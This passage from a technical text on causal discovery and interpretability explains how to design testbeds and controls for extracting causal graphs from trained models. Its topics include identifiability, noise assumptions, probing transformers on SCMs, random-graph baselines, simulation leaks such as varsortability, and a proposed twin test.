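| Variable set from outside | Variables that respond | Members of the class that remain | Edges still open |
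|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | 1 | none |
| B | C, D | 1 | none |
| C | D | 2 | A — B |
| D | none | 3 | A — B and B — C |

Intervening on a variable reveals the direction of every edge that touches it. If the designers set B, C responds and A does not, so the arrows are A → B and B → C. Meek's first rule then gives C → D. If they set D, nothing responds, which establishes only C → D. No rule then orients the other two edges, so A ← B → C → D and A ← B ← C → D remain possible.

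Designers who draw the generator at random need interventions that can tell all members of the class apart. Intervening on B can't separate A ← B ← C → D from A ← B ← C ← D, because only A responds in both. That intervention still raises the limit on exact recovery from 1/4 to 3/4, and adding a separate intervention on C raises it to 1. In general, it is enough to intervene, one variable at a time, on a set that includes at least one end of every edge. If every pair of variables is joined by an edge, that set must include at least all the variables but one.

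Interventions require more data, and the data should show which variable the designers set. They also require the ability to set a variable, which scientists often lack. For example, nobody can set the mass of a star.

Even unlimited interventions may not determine the equations. Suppose X is 0 or 1 and N is standard normal noise. One generator uses Y = X + N. Another uses Y = X + N when X is 0 and Y = X − N when X is 1. Because N is symmetric around zero, the two generators give the same distributions under observation and under every intervention, but they give different counterfactuals for individual cases. If X was 0 and Y was 1.5, then N was 1.5. Had X been 1 instead, Y would have been 2.5 under the first generator and −0.5 under the second.

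*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) constructs a continuous example in which a parameter has no effect on any observational or interventional distribution but can change the answer to a counterfactual question. If the answer key includes equations, designers must therefore restrict the form of the equations or put counterfactual answers in the training data.

### Restrictions on the noise

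A generator's graph is identifiable from observations alone if its equations are linear with non-normal noise or nonlinear with additive noise. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) lists two other kinds of generator with this property. One has linear equations with normal noise of equal variance. The other is the post-nonlinear model, which adds the noise and then applies a further invertible nonlinear function.

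Equal noise variances make an arrow's direction identifiable because a cause adds variance to its effect. Suppose A is pure noise with variance 1, and B = A + N, where N also has variance 1. Then B has variance 2. Reversing the arrow would require A = 0.5B plus a remainder with variance 0.5. The noise variances would then be 2 for B and 0.5 for A, which breaks the equal-variance restriction. In a larger graph, an extractor can rebuild a causal order by repeatedly picking the variable with the least variance left after accounting for those already picked.

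The evidence disappears if someone rescales A and B to variance 1, because the two directions then fit equally well. Assuming equal noise is therefore a weak basis for scientific claims, since units of measurement in science are often arbitrary.

Non-normal noise leaves evidence that survives rescaling. Suppose A and N are each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and B = A + N. In the reverse direction, the remainder A − 0.5B is always 0 when B is 2 but −1 or 1 when B is 0, so it isn't independent noise. Correlations alone don't contain this evidence, so the model has to learn the shape of the distribution to preserve it. If the noise is nearly normal, or if the designers round the values too coarsely, exact recovery may stay close to chance even though the two generators are distinguishable in principle.

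These results hold only for a given list of candidates. A list limited to models with equal noise variances excludes the reversed model with variances 2 and 0.5. If the designers add that model, the direction is no longer identifiable.

### Assumptions learned from training data

An extractor can learn such restrictions without anyone stating them. In amortised causal discovery, researchers train a network on many synthetic datasets labelled with their true graphs, then use it to predict the graph of a new dataset. Lopez-Paz and colleagues suggested in a 2015 paper that this approach could overcome the usual limits on identifiability.

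Montagna and colleagues tested the idea on CSIvA, a transformer for amortised causal discovery. They used graphs with two variables and one arrow, so the model only had to predict the arrow's direction, and random guessing would be wrong half the time. The training set typically contained 15,000 datasets with 1,500 observations each. They standardised the data so that the variables' scale would give no clue to the direction.

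When the test data came from the same kind of generator as the training data, most of the trained networks made few errors and did about as well as algorithms designed for that kind. They did not generalise to kinds of equation or noise that were missing from the training data. Training on a mix of identifiable kinds improved generalisation considerably. Montagna and colleagues conclude that the usual identifiability theory applies to amortised methods, with the training data supplying the assumptions. They argue that the ideal network would give every graph in the equivalence class the same probability when the data do not identify the generator.

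The experiments cover only two variables, but the lesson applies to any extractor that learns from examples. Suppose designers train an extractor on hundreds of models whose generators all have equal noise, then test it on more such models. A high score shows that the extractor works when equal noise is a safe assumption. To measure how much it depends on that assumption, they should also test it on models whose generators have other kinds of noise.

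### Brackets, markers and layers in grammars

Text rarely shows where its phrases begin and end. The grammar with S → N P and P → V N generates the same eight sentences as the one with S → Q N and Q → N V. Designers can distinguish the two by putting brackets around every phrase of two or more words. The first grammar then produces [dogs [chase cats]] and the second [[dogs chase] cats], so the text shows the shape of each tree. Brackets also make answers easier to check, because a program can always decide whether two bracketed grammars generate the same strings, which is impossible for context-free grammars in general. Brackets don't determine the names of the nonterminals, or whether the grammar has one noun category or two that behave identically.

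A marker word that belongs to a single rule has a similar effect. The rules S → s N P and P → p V N produce sentences like "s dogs p chase cats", while S → s Q N and Q → q N V produce sentences like "s q dogs chase cats". Anyone who knows which rule each marker begins, and how many parts follow it, can rebuild the tree from left to right.

Both methods work only if the candidate grammars are restricted. A grammar can treat brackets and markers as ordinary words, so other grammars could generate the same text with trees that don't follow them. The designers have to exclude those grammars from the candidates and tell the extractor that they are excluded.

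Layering restricts the grammar without adding anything to the text. If every rule replaces a symbol with exactly two symbols from the next level, a string of four visible symbols can have only one tree shape, with the first two grouped together and the last two grouped together. The tree shape is therefore known in advance, and only the categories and rules are left to find. Allen-Zhu and Li's layered grammars are harder because their rules can produce two or three symbols. A string of five symbols produced by two levels of rules could be grouped as two and three or as three and two.

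The more clearly the text shows its structure, the weaker a good score is as evidence of extraction, because the extractor might only be finding the brackets. One compromise is to bracket a small share of the training sentences and score the extractor's trees on sentences without brackets. The same rules generate both kinds of sentence, so even a small share can in principle determine the tree shapes, provided it covers every rule often enough for the model to learn it.

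### A tree that gradient descent can find

Nichani and colleagues built their testbed on a known order, with a fixed graph and a new table of transition probabilities for each sequence. In the main version, each position has at most one parent. In one example, position 1 is the parent of positions 2 and 3, position 2 is the parent of 4, and position 3 is the parent of 5. For positions without a parent, the generator draws symbols according to the table's long-run frequencies, except at the last position. There, it draws a symbol uniformly at random, then uses the table to draw the symbol that the model has to predict.

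Because the table keeps changing, the model has to estimate the relevant row from the sequence. It can find the positions whose parents hold the same symbol as the last position, then count the symbols at those positions. In the trained transformers, the first attention layer copies each parent's symbol to its child's position, and the second finds the matching positions and averages their symbols.

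The tree is unique for two reasons. First, any earlier position is connected to position i only through i's parent. Information can't increase as it passes along a path (the data processing inequality), so no earlier position has higher mutual information with i than the parent does, and the assumptions described below rule out ties with the parent. Second, the order rules out i's children, which might otherwise be just as informative about i as its parent. An ideal extractor can therefore choose the most informative earlier position as the parent of each i, or no parent if every earlier position has zero mutual information with i.

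Nichani and colleagues point out that this procedure is a special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm, which finds the tree with the largest total mutual information. Without an order, that algorithm returns an undirected tree. Any variable could be the root, so a tree over 20 variables would represent a class of 20 DAGs.

Their main theorem shows that gradient descent follows the same logic. It concerns a simplified transformer that keeps only the blocks of weights that matter in the full one, and it trains the first attention layer before the second. It makes the following assumptions:

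- Every transition has at least some minimum probability.
- A parent's symbol carries information about its child's symbol.
- The procedure for drawing tables treats all symbols alike.
- A sizeable share of positions have parents.
- The sequence is long compared with the number of leaves in any one tree.

Under these conditions, some training settings make every position with a parent attend almost entirely to that parent in the first layer. The attention that goes elsewhere is at most proportional to 1/T, where T is the sequence length. The prediction loss also approaches its minimum as the sequence grows relative to the number of leaves.

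An extractor can read the graph from this layer by taking the largest attention weight for each position. Positions without parents spread their attention evenly over themselves and all earlier positions, so the extractor also needs a threshold to avoid adding false arrows to them.

The full transformers, which the theorem doesn't cover, showed the same pattern in experiments with several graphs. When positions had two or three parents, the transformers spread the graph over several attention heads, each finding one parent per position. An extractor would then have to combine the heads. Nichani and colleagues constructed weights that solve this version, but left open why training finds them.

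### Order from time

In a time series, a cause cannot follow its effect. Several recent papers use this ordering to argue that models trained to predict the next item already contain a causal graph.

Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, prove a result for several variables measured at regular intervals. An arrow from variable j to variable i with a delay of ℓ steps exists exactly when

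E[(∂ log p(Xᵢ,ₜ | past) / ∂Xⱼ,ₜ₋ℓ)²] > 0

The expression measures how strongly a small change in the earlier value of j would alter the predicted distribution of i, with the rest of the past held fixed. Besides some technical conditions on the functions, the theorem needs four assumptions:

- Hidden processes create no misleading dependence between a variable and values that do not cause it.
- No variable affects another within the same time step.
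- The model's window is long enough to include every direct cause.
- The data are faithful to the graph.

The theorem is about the distribution of the data, although the paper's title attributes the result to transformers. The graph is identifiable because of time and the four assumptions. The transformer is one way to estimate the conditional distribution, and Wang and colleagues note that any model that fits it would do.

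Wang and colleagues extract the graph by tracing each prediction back to its inputs with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method related to gradients. They avoid raw attention weights because deep layers mix information from many inputs. They then average the relevance scores and keep the k highest for each variable. Because k determines how many arrows the extracted graph contains, a testbed should set it without consulting the true graph. In simulations, the method's F1 matched or exceeded that of established causal discovery algorithms, with the clearest gains on complex data. The architecture does not model hidden variables or effects within a time step, so they suggest passing the extracted graph to algorithms that can handle them.

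In *Your Autoregressive Model Already Knows the Causal Graph*, Math and Lienhart work with sequences of discrete events, such as fault codes from vehicles. Their method, TRACE, uses a pretrained model's probabilities to estimate conditional mutual information and test for independence. They prove that training to predict the next event minimises an upper bound on the error in the causal graph. This is a reason to expect better predictors to yield better graphs, but the error can stay large even as the bound falls. On simulated data with 200 to 8,000 event types and on vehicle records with 29,100, they report an F1 more than 20 points above the strongest alternative.

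*Models with a Cause* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2026) proves that existing algorithms can recover a unique causal model from text when the tokens have a temporal order and satisfy the standard causal assumptions. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also trained transformers on mixtures of Markov chains to see whether the models learn the statistical properties that these algorithms need. The transformers learned them, but they did so by learning which continuations are more probable than others rather than the exact probabilities. This could cause errors in extractors like TRACE, which use a model's probabilities as estimates of the true ones. Designers can check for this by comparing the model's probabilities with the true ones on the testbed before they extract anything.

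*Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)* reports a negative result. A simple product of weight matrices from a model trained on next-step prediction at first seemed to reveal which series help predict which others, and interventional data seemed to improve the result, but only a narrow finding survived further controls. A known time order makes the graph identifiable, but a particular set of weights may not contain that graph.

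### 59,049 causal models in one transformer

Butkus and Kriegeskorte (2025), in *Causal Discovery and Inference through Next-Token Prediction*, combined several of these methods. Their SCMs have four variables, and each variable follows the equation

Vⱼ = wⱼⱼ + (the sum of wᵢⱼVᵢ over all earlier variables) + Uⱼ

The noise terms Uⱼ are normal and have equal variance. Each SCM has four constants and six weights, one for each possible arrow. Each of these ten numbers is −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3¹⁰ = 59,049 SCMs.

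They trained a 12-layer transformer on two kinds of strings about these SCMs, written in an artificial language. Each string identifies an SCM by an arbitrary four-letter code. A data string lists up to two interventions and then values sampled under them. An inference string lists one or two observations and up to two interventions, followed by the correct counterfactual mean and standard deviation of each variable. For 1,000 randomly chosen SCMs, the training set contained only data strings.

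The evidence identifies the generator in several ways. The order of the variables is enough by itself, because predicting each variable from the earlier ones gives a unique set of weights and constants. If the order were unknown, either the equal noise or the interventions would reveal the directions. For most SCMs, the counterfactual answers add further evidence. No two of the 59,049 SCMs are equivalent, so a perfect extractor could recover each one exactly.

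Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested the transformer on 10,000 counterfactual queries. The table shows the mean absolute errors of the transformer and of a baseline that always gives the average answer.

| Training strings for the SCM | Error in the mean, baseline | Error in the mean, transformer | Error in the standard deviation, baseline | Error in the standard deviation, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
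| Data and inference | 2.340 | 0.017 | 0.153 | 0.000 |
| Data only | 2.237 | 0.016 | 0.156 | 0.001 |

The second row is more important because the transformer had never seen a counterfactual answer for these SCMs. It must have learned each SCM from the data strings and applied an inference method it had learned from the other SCMs. Butkus and Kriegeskorte present this as evidence against Judea Pearl's argument that networks trained on prediction can learn only associations. They point out that passively observed text may still describe interventions. The evidence regime and the training objective both affect what such a network can learn about causes.

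They then tried to read the weights from the transformer's activations at the last letter of the code. They trained linear probes on 57,049 SCMs and tested them on 1,000 others. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The table gives the accuracy in percent at three layers and the best accuracy at any layer.

| Quantity | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 12 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant of V₁ | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
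| Constant of V₂ | 43 | 70 | 62 | 70 |
| Constant of V₃ | 39 | 56 | 43 | 56 |
| Constant of V₄ | 36 | 50 | 46 | 50 |
| V₁ → V₂ | 46 | 76 | 72 | 76 |
| V₂ → V₃ | 43 | 77 | 67 | 77 |
| V₃ → V₄ | 46 | 69 | 66 | 69 |
| V₁ → V₃ | 38 | 59 | 66 | 67 |
| V₂ → V₄ | 38 | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| V₁ → V₄ | 36 | 45 | 64 | 65 |

Most of these results are well above chance, but they fall far short of recovering the SCM. If the errors were independent, the best probes would get all ten numbers right for about 2% of SCMs. Identifiability ruled out ambiguity in the data as a reason for failure, but it did not guarantee extraction.

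The missing information was somewhere in the transformer. If the transformer had used the wrong constant for V₄ in half of the SCMs, many of its predictions for V₄ would have been off by 1 or more, and its average error would have been far larger than 0.017. The probes may have missed the information because the transformer encodes it nonlinearly or computes part of it at later positions. Butkus (2025) reports in a thread about the paper that the full version also uses small neural networks (multilayer perceptrons) as probes, which can read nonlinear codes.

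Another possible explanation is that the transformer stores each variable's average and its total effect on the others, then answers queries from those. This would fit the steady fall in accuracy for the constants from V₁ to V₄, because the constant of V₁ is also its average when nobody intervenes, whereas the average of V₄ depends on all four constants and all six arrow weights. Given the order, the averages and total effects determine the ten original numbers, so they would be the same SCM in another form. Designers could test this by training probes on averages and total effects, converting the results to weights and scoring those.

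Butkus and Kriegeskorte also edited the activations. In one example, they adjusted the layer 3 activations until the probe's reading of the weight from V₁ to V₂ changed from 0 to 1, and the transformer's predictions changed to match the altered SCM. This suggests that the transformer uses the information the probe reads. The edit's success at layer 3 is surprising because the probe for this weight was only 40% accurate there, so a single example is weak support. According to Butkus, the full paper contains more quantitative results on these edits.

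### Weights that cancel

Restricting the weights to −1, 0 and 1 can mislead extractors that rely on independence tests. If the arrows V₁ → V₂ and V₂ → V₃ have weight 1 and V₁ → V₃ has weight −1, the two paths from V₁ to V₃ cancel, as in Averin and colleagues' example, and the tests miss the direct arrow.

With equal noise, setting every weight to 1 causes a different problem, because two variables joined by an arrow can then look independent. Without the constants, and with noise of variance 1, the equations are V₂ = V₁ + U₂ and V₃ = V₁ + V₂ + U₃. The covariance of V₁ and V₂ is 1, their covariances with V₃ are 2 and 3, and the variance of V₃ is 6. The covariance of V₁ and V₂ given V₃ is 1 − (2 × 3)/6 = 0. V₁ and V₂ therefore look independent given V₃, and an extractor that relies on tests of conditional independence would remove the arrow between them.

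One of these two cancellations occurs whenever all three arrows among V₁, V₂ and V₃ are present. If the product of their weights is −1, V₁ and V₃ are independent. If the product is 1, V₁ and V₂ are independent given V₃. These cancellations affect 8 of the 27 possible combinations of the three weights, or 17,496 of the 59,049 SCMs, before counting any cancellations that involve V₄.

The SCMs are still identifiable. An extractor that predicts each variable from all the earlier ones finds the correct weights in both cases. Interventions help too. Holding V₂ fixed in the first example blocks the indirect path, so the direct effect of V₁ on V₃ appears.

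To evaluate extractors that rely on independence tests, designers should draw the weights from a continuous range. Wang and colleagues note that exact cancellations then have probability zero in linear models with normal noise. Near-cancellations can still mislead a test on finite data, and *Since Faithfulness Fails* identifies violations of faithfulness as a critical bottleneck for neural causal discovery. Montagna and colleagues reduced the risk by drawing positive and negative linear coefficients with absolute values between 0.5 and 3, which excludes very weak effects.

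### Whether identifiable data are too easy

These testbeds arguably avoid the difficulties of real science. Scientists often don't know the causal order, can intervene on only a few variables, and can't be sure they have measured every common cause. An extractor that finds a graph when the designers supply the order and several interventions may be useless without that help.

The objection is a sound warning about high scores, but it doesn't apply to low ones. If an extractor fails when the evidence determines the whole generator, missing evidence can't explain the failure, and the extractor is unlikely to do better on harder data. Identifiable testbeds are therefore a good first test.

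Designers can answer the rest of the objection by reporting an identifiable and a non-identifiable version side by side. For the four-variable chain, they could draw one member of the class at random for each run and choose coefficients that give every member the same observational distribution. They would train one model on observations alone and another on the same number of rows, some of them from labelled interventions on B and C. The table shows how to read the results when the true generator is A → B → C → D.

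| Answer with interventions | Answer from observations alone | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A → B → C → D | A — B — C — D | The extractor is right both times. |
| A → B → C → D | A → B → C → D | It overclaims without interventions, or the data contain a leak. |
| A — B — C — D | A — B — C — D | The extractor, or the model, does not use the interventions. |
| A → B → C ← D | A → B → C ← D | The extractor gets the class wrong, even with enough evidence to determine the DAG. |

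To tell overclaiming from a leak, designers need many runs with different members of the equivalence class. They can then check whether the share of exact matches from observations alone exceeds the limit of one quarter.

The comparison is fair only if both models predict their own data well, including the effects of any interventions in the data. Designers can then add versions between the two extremes. For example, a testbed for gene-knockout studies could allow interventions on some variables and hide a few common causes, with a separate answer key for what each version's data determine about the generator.

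## Controls that show a score measures extraction

A low score may mean that the extractor is poor, but too little evidence or a badly trained model can also produce one. A high score can come from luck, a powerful probe or a clue that the designers accidentally left in the data. Designers can tell these cases apart with a few extra measurements.

### Three causes of a low score

**The evidence leaves the class large.** This limits the exact-match score of even an extractor that knows the training distribution exactly, and designers can calculate that limit before training. The chain A → B → C → D belongs to an equivalence class of four graphs, so with observations alone the 1/k bound limits the exact-match rate to 25%. An extractor that scores 24% is therefore close to the best possible result. Scoring the class instead of the exact graph removes this cause of low scores.

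Designers can check whether the model learned the generator by comparing its predictions on new data with those of an ideal predictor, which knows the generator and computes the true probabilities. However, an average over all predictions can hide the model's failure to learn an arrow in the causal graph. If A and B have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.1, a model that ignores A when it predicts B has a mean squared error of 1.00 instead of 0.99. *Causal Local States* (2026) argues that the structure best suited to prediction from finite data need not be the causal graph, partly because some arrows matter much more for forecasts than others. Designers should therefore also test each arrow separately, by changing one input at a time and checking that the prediction moves by the right amount.

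**The extractor missed what the model learned.** Designers can run the extractor on a network whose weights they set by hand to implement the generator. If it fails there, training did not cause the failure. Success is weaker evidence, because a trained network may store the same information in another form. A model's abilities are also evidence of what it learned. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer answered counterfactual questions almost perfectly, so it must have held information that their linear probes missed.

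If the model can generate whole rows of data, designers can put a figure on each loss. They run a standard algorithm such as PC on the training data and again on the same number of rows sampled from the model. Suppose they get these results:

| Input | Method | Correct class |
|---|---|---|
| The true distribution | exact calculation | 100% |
| The training data | PC | 90% |
| Rows sampled from the model | PC | 70% |
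| The model itself | the extractor | 45% |

Finite data and PC's own errors account for the first 10 points lost, training for the next 20, and the extractor for the last 25. The split is approximate, since an extractor with full access to the weights might do better than PC does on samples.

### Predictions from non-causal tokens

A model can fit its training data well and still predict a variable from something other than that variable's causes. *CausalNTP* (Arpit, 2026) studied this with a fixed DAG of 64 variables. Each training sequence lists some of the variables with their values. The generator computes a value μ for each variable from its parents, then flips the sign with probability p (0.25 in the main experiments). In every sequence, one variable (the query) comes after all its parents, and the test concerns the model's prediction for the query.

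A predictor that uses only the parents should predict (1 − p)μ − pμ = (1 − 2p)μ, or half of μ when p is 0.25. If some of the query's effects also come before it, they give evidence about whether the sign flipped, so using them allows a better prediction. Arpit proves that the best predictor that uses these effects has a lower training loss than the best one that ignores them, but a higher error when the target is the unflipped value μ.

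The experiments used transformers with 4.8 to 85.1 million parameters. For models trained on sequences in causal order, where no effect comes before its cause, error rose sharply when the test sequences placed many of the query's effects before it. Models trained on sequences in random order, apart from the rule about the query's parents, did worst when no effects came before the query. Arpit's remedy, CausalNTP, trains the model on each sequence twice, once with the query's effects moved in front of it, and penalises any difference between the two predictions. It had the lowest error of the three methods at every number of preceding effects.

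A model trained on randomly ordered sequences is right to use effects, because they improve the predictions it was trained to make. Arpit describes this reliance on effects as a learning deficiency, which it is for a model that must reason only from causes. But a model that fit the training distribution perfectly would do worse on Arpit's test than one that ignored effects, so the test is a poor measure of whether a model has learned the generator's distribution.

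Input order can mislead extractors that list the inputs a prediction depends on. With random order, the list mixes causes with effects. With causal order, an extractor that rearranges the inputs to see how the model responds may be measuring the model's response to unfamiliar sequences. Designers can avoid this second problem by testing only on sequences that the generator could have produced in causal order.

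### Random graphs of the same density

Scores for recovered graphs can be high even when the extractor has only guessed. *Are You Doing Better Than Random Guessing?* (Petersen, 2024) gives the example of a true DAG with five variables and eight edges. When 1,000 random DAGs with seven edges were compared with it, the median skeleton precision was 0.86 and the median recall was 0.75. Connecting all ten pairs of variables gives a skeleton F1 of 0.89.

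The reason is simple arithmetic. If the true graph has m edges, the answer has n, and there are M pairs of variables, then random placement gives

expected precision = m / M
expected recall = n / M

The number of correct edges in a random graph follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, so designers can calculate exactly how often such a graph would do as well as the extractor. In the four-variable chain, three of the six pairs have an edge. A random graph with three edges has an expected precision of 0.5 and a 1 in 20 chance of getting the whole skeleton right. One perfect skeleton on four variables is therefore weak evidence, and designers need several generators or larger graphs.

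On larger graphs, even modest agreement with the answer key can beat chance. Petersen applies the test to an algorithm's graph of possible causes of depression and heart disease in 3,145 Danish men, using a graph drawn by experts as the answer key. Each graph had 30 edges out of a possible 231, and the two shared 10. If the edges were placed at random, the graphs would share about four, and the probability of sharing 10 or more would be 0.002. Yet two thirds of the algorithm's edges were absent from the experts' graph.

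No such formula is available for arrows, because each arrow limits where the others can go without creating a loop. Petersen uses simulation instead. For each true graph, designers draw a random DAG whose number of edges is taken from the extractor's answers, and score it the same way. If the extractor returns CPDAGs, they first convert the random DAGs to CPDAGs. *Nonasymptotic causal structure learning in generalized linear DAGs with continuous optimization* (2026) uses a version of this control and reports how often the random graph's SHD is at least as good as the method's. *Score matching through the roof* (2024) orients only the identifiable edges of its random graphs, so that the baseline is not penalized for orienting the others.

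A stricter baseline keeps the shape of the graph and shuffles the variable names. *Toward Falsifying Causal Graphs Using a Permutation-Based Test* (Eulig, Mastakouri and colleagues, 2025) uses this method to judge whether a proposed graph fits data better than chance. An extractor that knows only that the skeleton is a chain of four variables has a 1 in 12 chance of guessing it correctly, compared with 1 in 20 if it picks three edges at random. Scoring against the shuffled baseline therefore gives no credit for knowing what kind of graph the designers like to use.

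### Untrained networks and control tasks

A probe can extract a good deal of information from an untrained network, because random weights still pass on information about the input and the probe may learn to compute the answer from it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, therefore, only accuracy above that of the untrained network is evidence that the network learned something in training.

A model trained on a different generator with the same symbols is an even better control than an untrained network, because training on any structured text may make activations easier to probe. If a probe for grammar 1 does equally well on a model trained on grammar 1 and a model trained on grammar 2, its score does not show that the first model learned grammar 1.

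In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed another control, called a control task. They assigned each word in a vocabulary a random label, used the same label wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The model cannot have learned these random labels, so accuracy on this task measures how well the probe can memorise. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

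For a grammar with three visible symbols, designers could assign a random label to each of the 27 possible three-symbol sequences. If a probe identifies the real nonterminals 94% of the time and the random labels 90% of the time, its selectivity is only 4 points. The model may still represent the nonterminals, but the probe could have got most of its score by memorising short sequences. A simpler probe would make a more convincing test because it would be less able to memorise them.

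Control tasks matter less when the probe has to generalise to new items. Butkus and Kriegeskorte tested their probes on causal models left out of the probes' training, so memorised labels would not help.

### A result that failed its controls

An extractor also needs to be compared with a standard causal discovery algorithm that receives only the raw data. If the algorithm does as well, a good score may still show that extraction works, but not that using a model helps discover causes.

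Lade and colleagues ran this comparison, among others, in *Prediction Bottlenecks Don't Discover Causal Structure (But Here's What They Actually Do)*. They had trained Mamba, a type of sequence model, to predict the next values of several time series. Their extractor multiplied the model's output weights by its input weights and took the absolute values:

S = |W_out W_in|

A large entry in row i and column j counted as an arrow from series j to series i. The score was the AUROC. Early experiments suggested that the extractor recovered which series help predict which others (Granger causality). They also suggested that adding data from interventions made it significantly better than a standard regression method in all 12 settings tested (p < 10⁻⁵). The table shows the later results for these claims.

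| Control | Result |
|---|---|
| Linear model in place of Mamba | It did at least as well on all six simulated datasets (0.99 against 0.93 on one with ten series). |
| Lasso, a regression that drops weak predictors | It scored 0.98 on 20 simulated series, against 0.73 for the extractor. |
| PCMCI and Granger tests on the Lorenz-96 weather model | They scored 0.986 and 0.979, against 0.722 for the extractor. |
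| Equal amounts of data with and without interventions | The extractor's gain from interventions fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. |
| Interventions that hold a variable at a constant | The advantage over Lasso was significant in 3 of 12 settings and averaged 0.002. |
| Granger tests on the same interventions | They gained 0.095 with 30 series, more than the extractor did. |

The original comparison gave the extractor more data along with the interventions. This extra data explains roughly 60% of the gain according to the paper's summary, but most of it according to the detailed results. The original interventions also replaced a variable's value with random noise at every step, and Lade and colleagues attribute the rest of the gain to robustness against these corrupted values.

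Increasing the number of random seeds from 5 in the first experiment to 20 in the second did not reveal either problem and only made the misleading result look more certain.

The answer key also needs checking, as a test on climate records showed. The first version of the key included an arrow in each direction between two indices that measure the same physical signal with opposite signs. Granger tests scored 0.819 against that key, the highest of six methods. Removing the two arrows dropped Granger tests to last place, at 0.605, and moved the Mamba extractor from fourth place to first. Only three arrows remained in the key, so both rankings are weak evidence of which method is best.

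These results are strong evidence against this extractor as a discovery method. They don't show that the information was absent from Mamba, since the extractor ignores everything between the input and output weights. The model also predicted worse than tuned regressions in all 48 runs of one set of tests, so some of the failure may have come from training. The extractor beat the regressions by an average of 0.121 in one setting with mildly nonlinear data, but Lade and colleagues did not test whether this holds for other numbers of series or amounts of data.

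### Clues left by simulation

Simulated data can reveal the direction of arrows that the independences leave open. For example, variances often grow along the arrows, even when designers draw the coefficients and noise levels at random.

Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, measure this clue with varsortability, the share of directed paths that lead from a lower-variance variable to a higher-variance one. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and 0.5 means that variance is no help. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in their linear simulations, which followed common practice, and was 0.57 in a real protein signalling dataset.

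To test how much this clue helps, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method called sortnregress. It sorts the variables by variance, then uses Lasso to predict each from the earlier ones. On the raw data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known discovery algorithms. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, those algorithms recovered neither the true DAG nor its equivalence class. Variance is also a clue in nonlinear data. On one type of random graph, drawing an arrow from every lower-variance variable to every higher-variance one gave an average SID of 7.7, compared with 27.9 for a random order.

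Rescaling does not remove every clue to the direction of the arrows. Suppose each variable in the chain A → B → C → D equals the previous one plus noise of variance 1, so the variances are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Rescaling makes them all 1, but the correlations between neighbours are still 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87, increasing in the direction of the arrows. Reisach and colleagues show that a rule based on this pattern can tell a chain from its reverse more often than chance, even though the two are Markov equivalent. The reliable remedy is to match the coefficients across the class. Designers who can't do that should report varsortability and sortnregress's score alongside the extractor's score.

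### Clues in the format

The order of the columns in a dataset can affect the learned network more than the amount of data does. Kitson and Constantinou (2022), in *The Impact of Variable Ordering on Bayesian Network Structure Learning*, generated data from 16 known networks with 8 to 109 variables and tested several discovery algorithms. One of them, hill-climbing, starts with no arrows and repeatedly makes the single change that most improves the network's score. When both directions of an arrow score equally well, the algorithm chooses between them by column order.

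Putting causes before effects raised hill-climbing's average F1 by 0.215 over alphabetical order and by 0.412 over the reverse order. Using 100 times as much data raised it by only 0.161. Kitson and Constantinou compared CPDAGs, so the gains don't come only from guessing directions that the data leave open. A wrong guess early in the search can lead to false colliders and extra edges later. PC-Stable, which was designed to be insensitive to order, had an F1 difference of only 0.036 between the best and worst orders.

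Any program that prints variables in the order it generated them gives a language model or an extractor a clue about which way the arrows point. Names can give clues too. An extractor built on a language model might draw an arrow from "smoking" to "cancer" without looking at the trained model, and even the letters A to D may suggest an order. Designers should assign names and column positions at random for each generator. They can also score the extractor when it has everything except the trained model. If that score is still above chance, the information came from somewhere other than the trained model.

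### The twin test

These controls find only the leaks their designers think of. The 1/k bound suggests a more general check, which could be called the twin test. This test is a proposal, not an established procedure.

1. Choose two members of one equivalence class and match their coefficients, so that they produce the same training distribution.
2. Train many models on each, with fresh data and a new random seed every time.
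3. Run the extractor on all the models without telling it which twin each came from.
4. Compare how often it gives each answer for the two twins.

Without a leak, the trained models have the same distribution for both twins, so the extractor's answers must have the same distribution too. Individual answers may still differ between seeds. If the extractor tends to name the correct twin, it has found a leak.

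The test also works for larger classes. Suppose the designers train 100 models on each of the four members of the chain's class and test three extractors. Each cell below lists how many times an extractor chose root A, B, C and D, in that order.

| True root | Extractor with a habit | Extractor with a leak | Extractor with a reversed leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 70 |
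| B | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 70, 10, 10 | 10, 10, 70, 10 |
| C | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 10, 70, 10 | 10, 70, 10, 10 |
| D | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 10, 10, 10, 70 | 70, 10, 10, 10 |
| Exact matches | 25% | 70% | 10% |

The first extractor passes because its preference for root A does not depend on the truth. (Real counts would vary a little from row to row.) The second clearly fails. It gets 280 of the 400 exactly right, whereas an extractor without a leak would get 120 or more in only about 1% of experiments.

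Designers who looked only at exact matches would miss the third, because its rate is below chance. But its answers change with the true root, which is impossible without a leak. For example, it might sort the variables by variance in the wrong direction. Designers should therefore compare all the rows of the table, for instance with a chi-squared test.

When a twin test fails, designers can look for the leak by removing one suspected clue at a time until the rows become alike. They should check the data first. If they used coefficients of 1 and equal noise for both the chain and its reverse, the correlations between neighbours would be 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87 for the chain, and 0.87, 0.82 and 0.71 for its reverse. The two generators would then not be twins, and an extractor that told them apart would be using legitimate evidence.

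A bad extractor can pass the test. One that always returns the same graph passes every time, so designers also need to know how often an extractor finds the right class.

### When the model's mechanism is not unique

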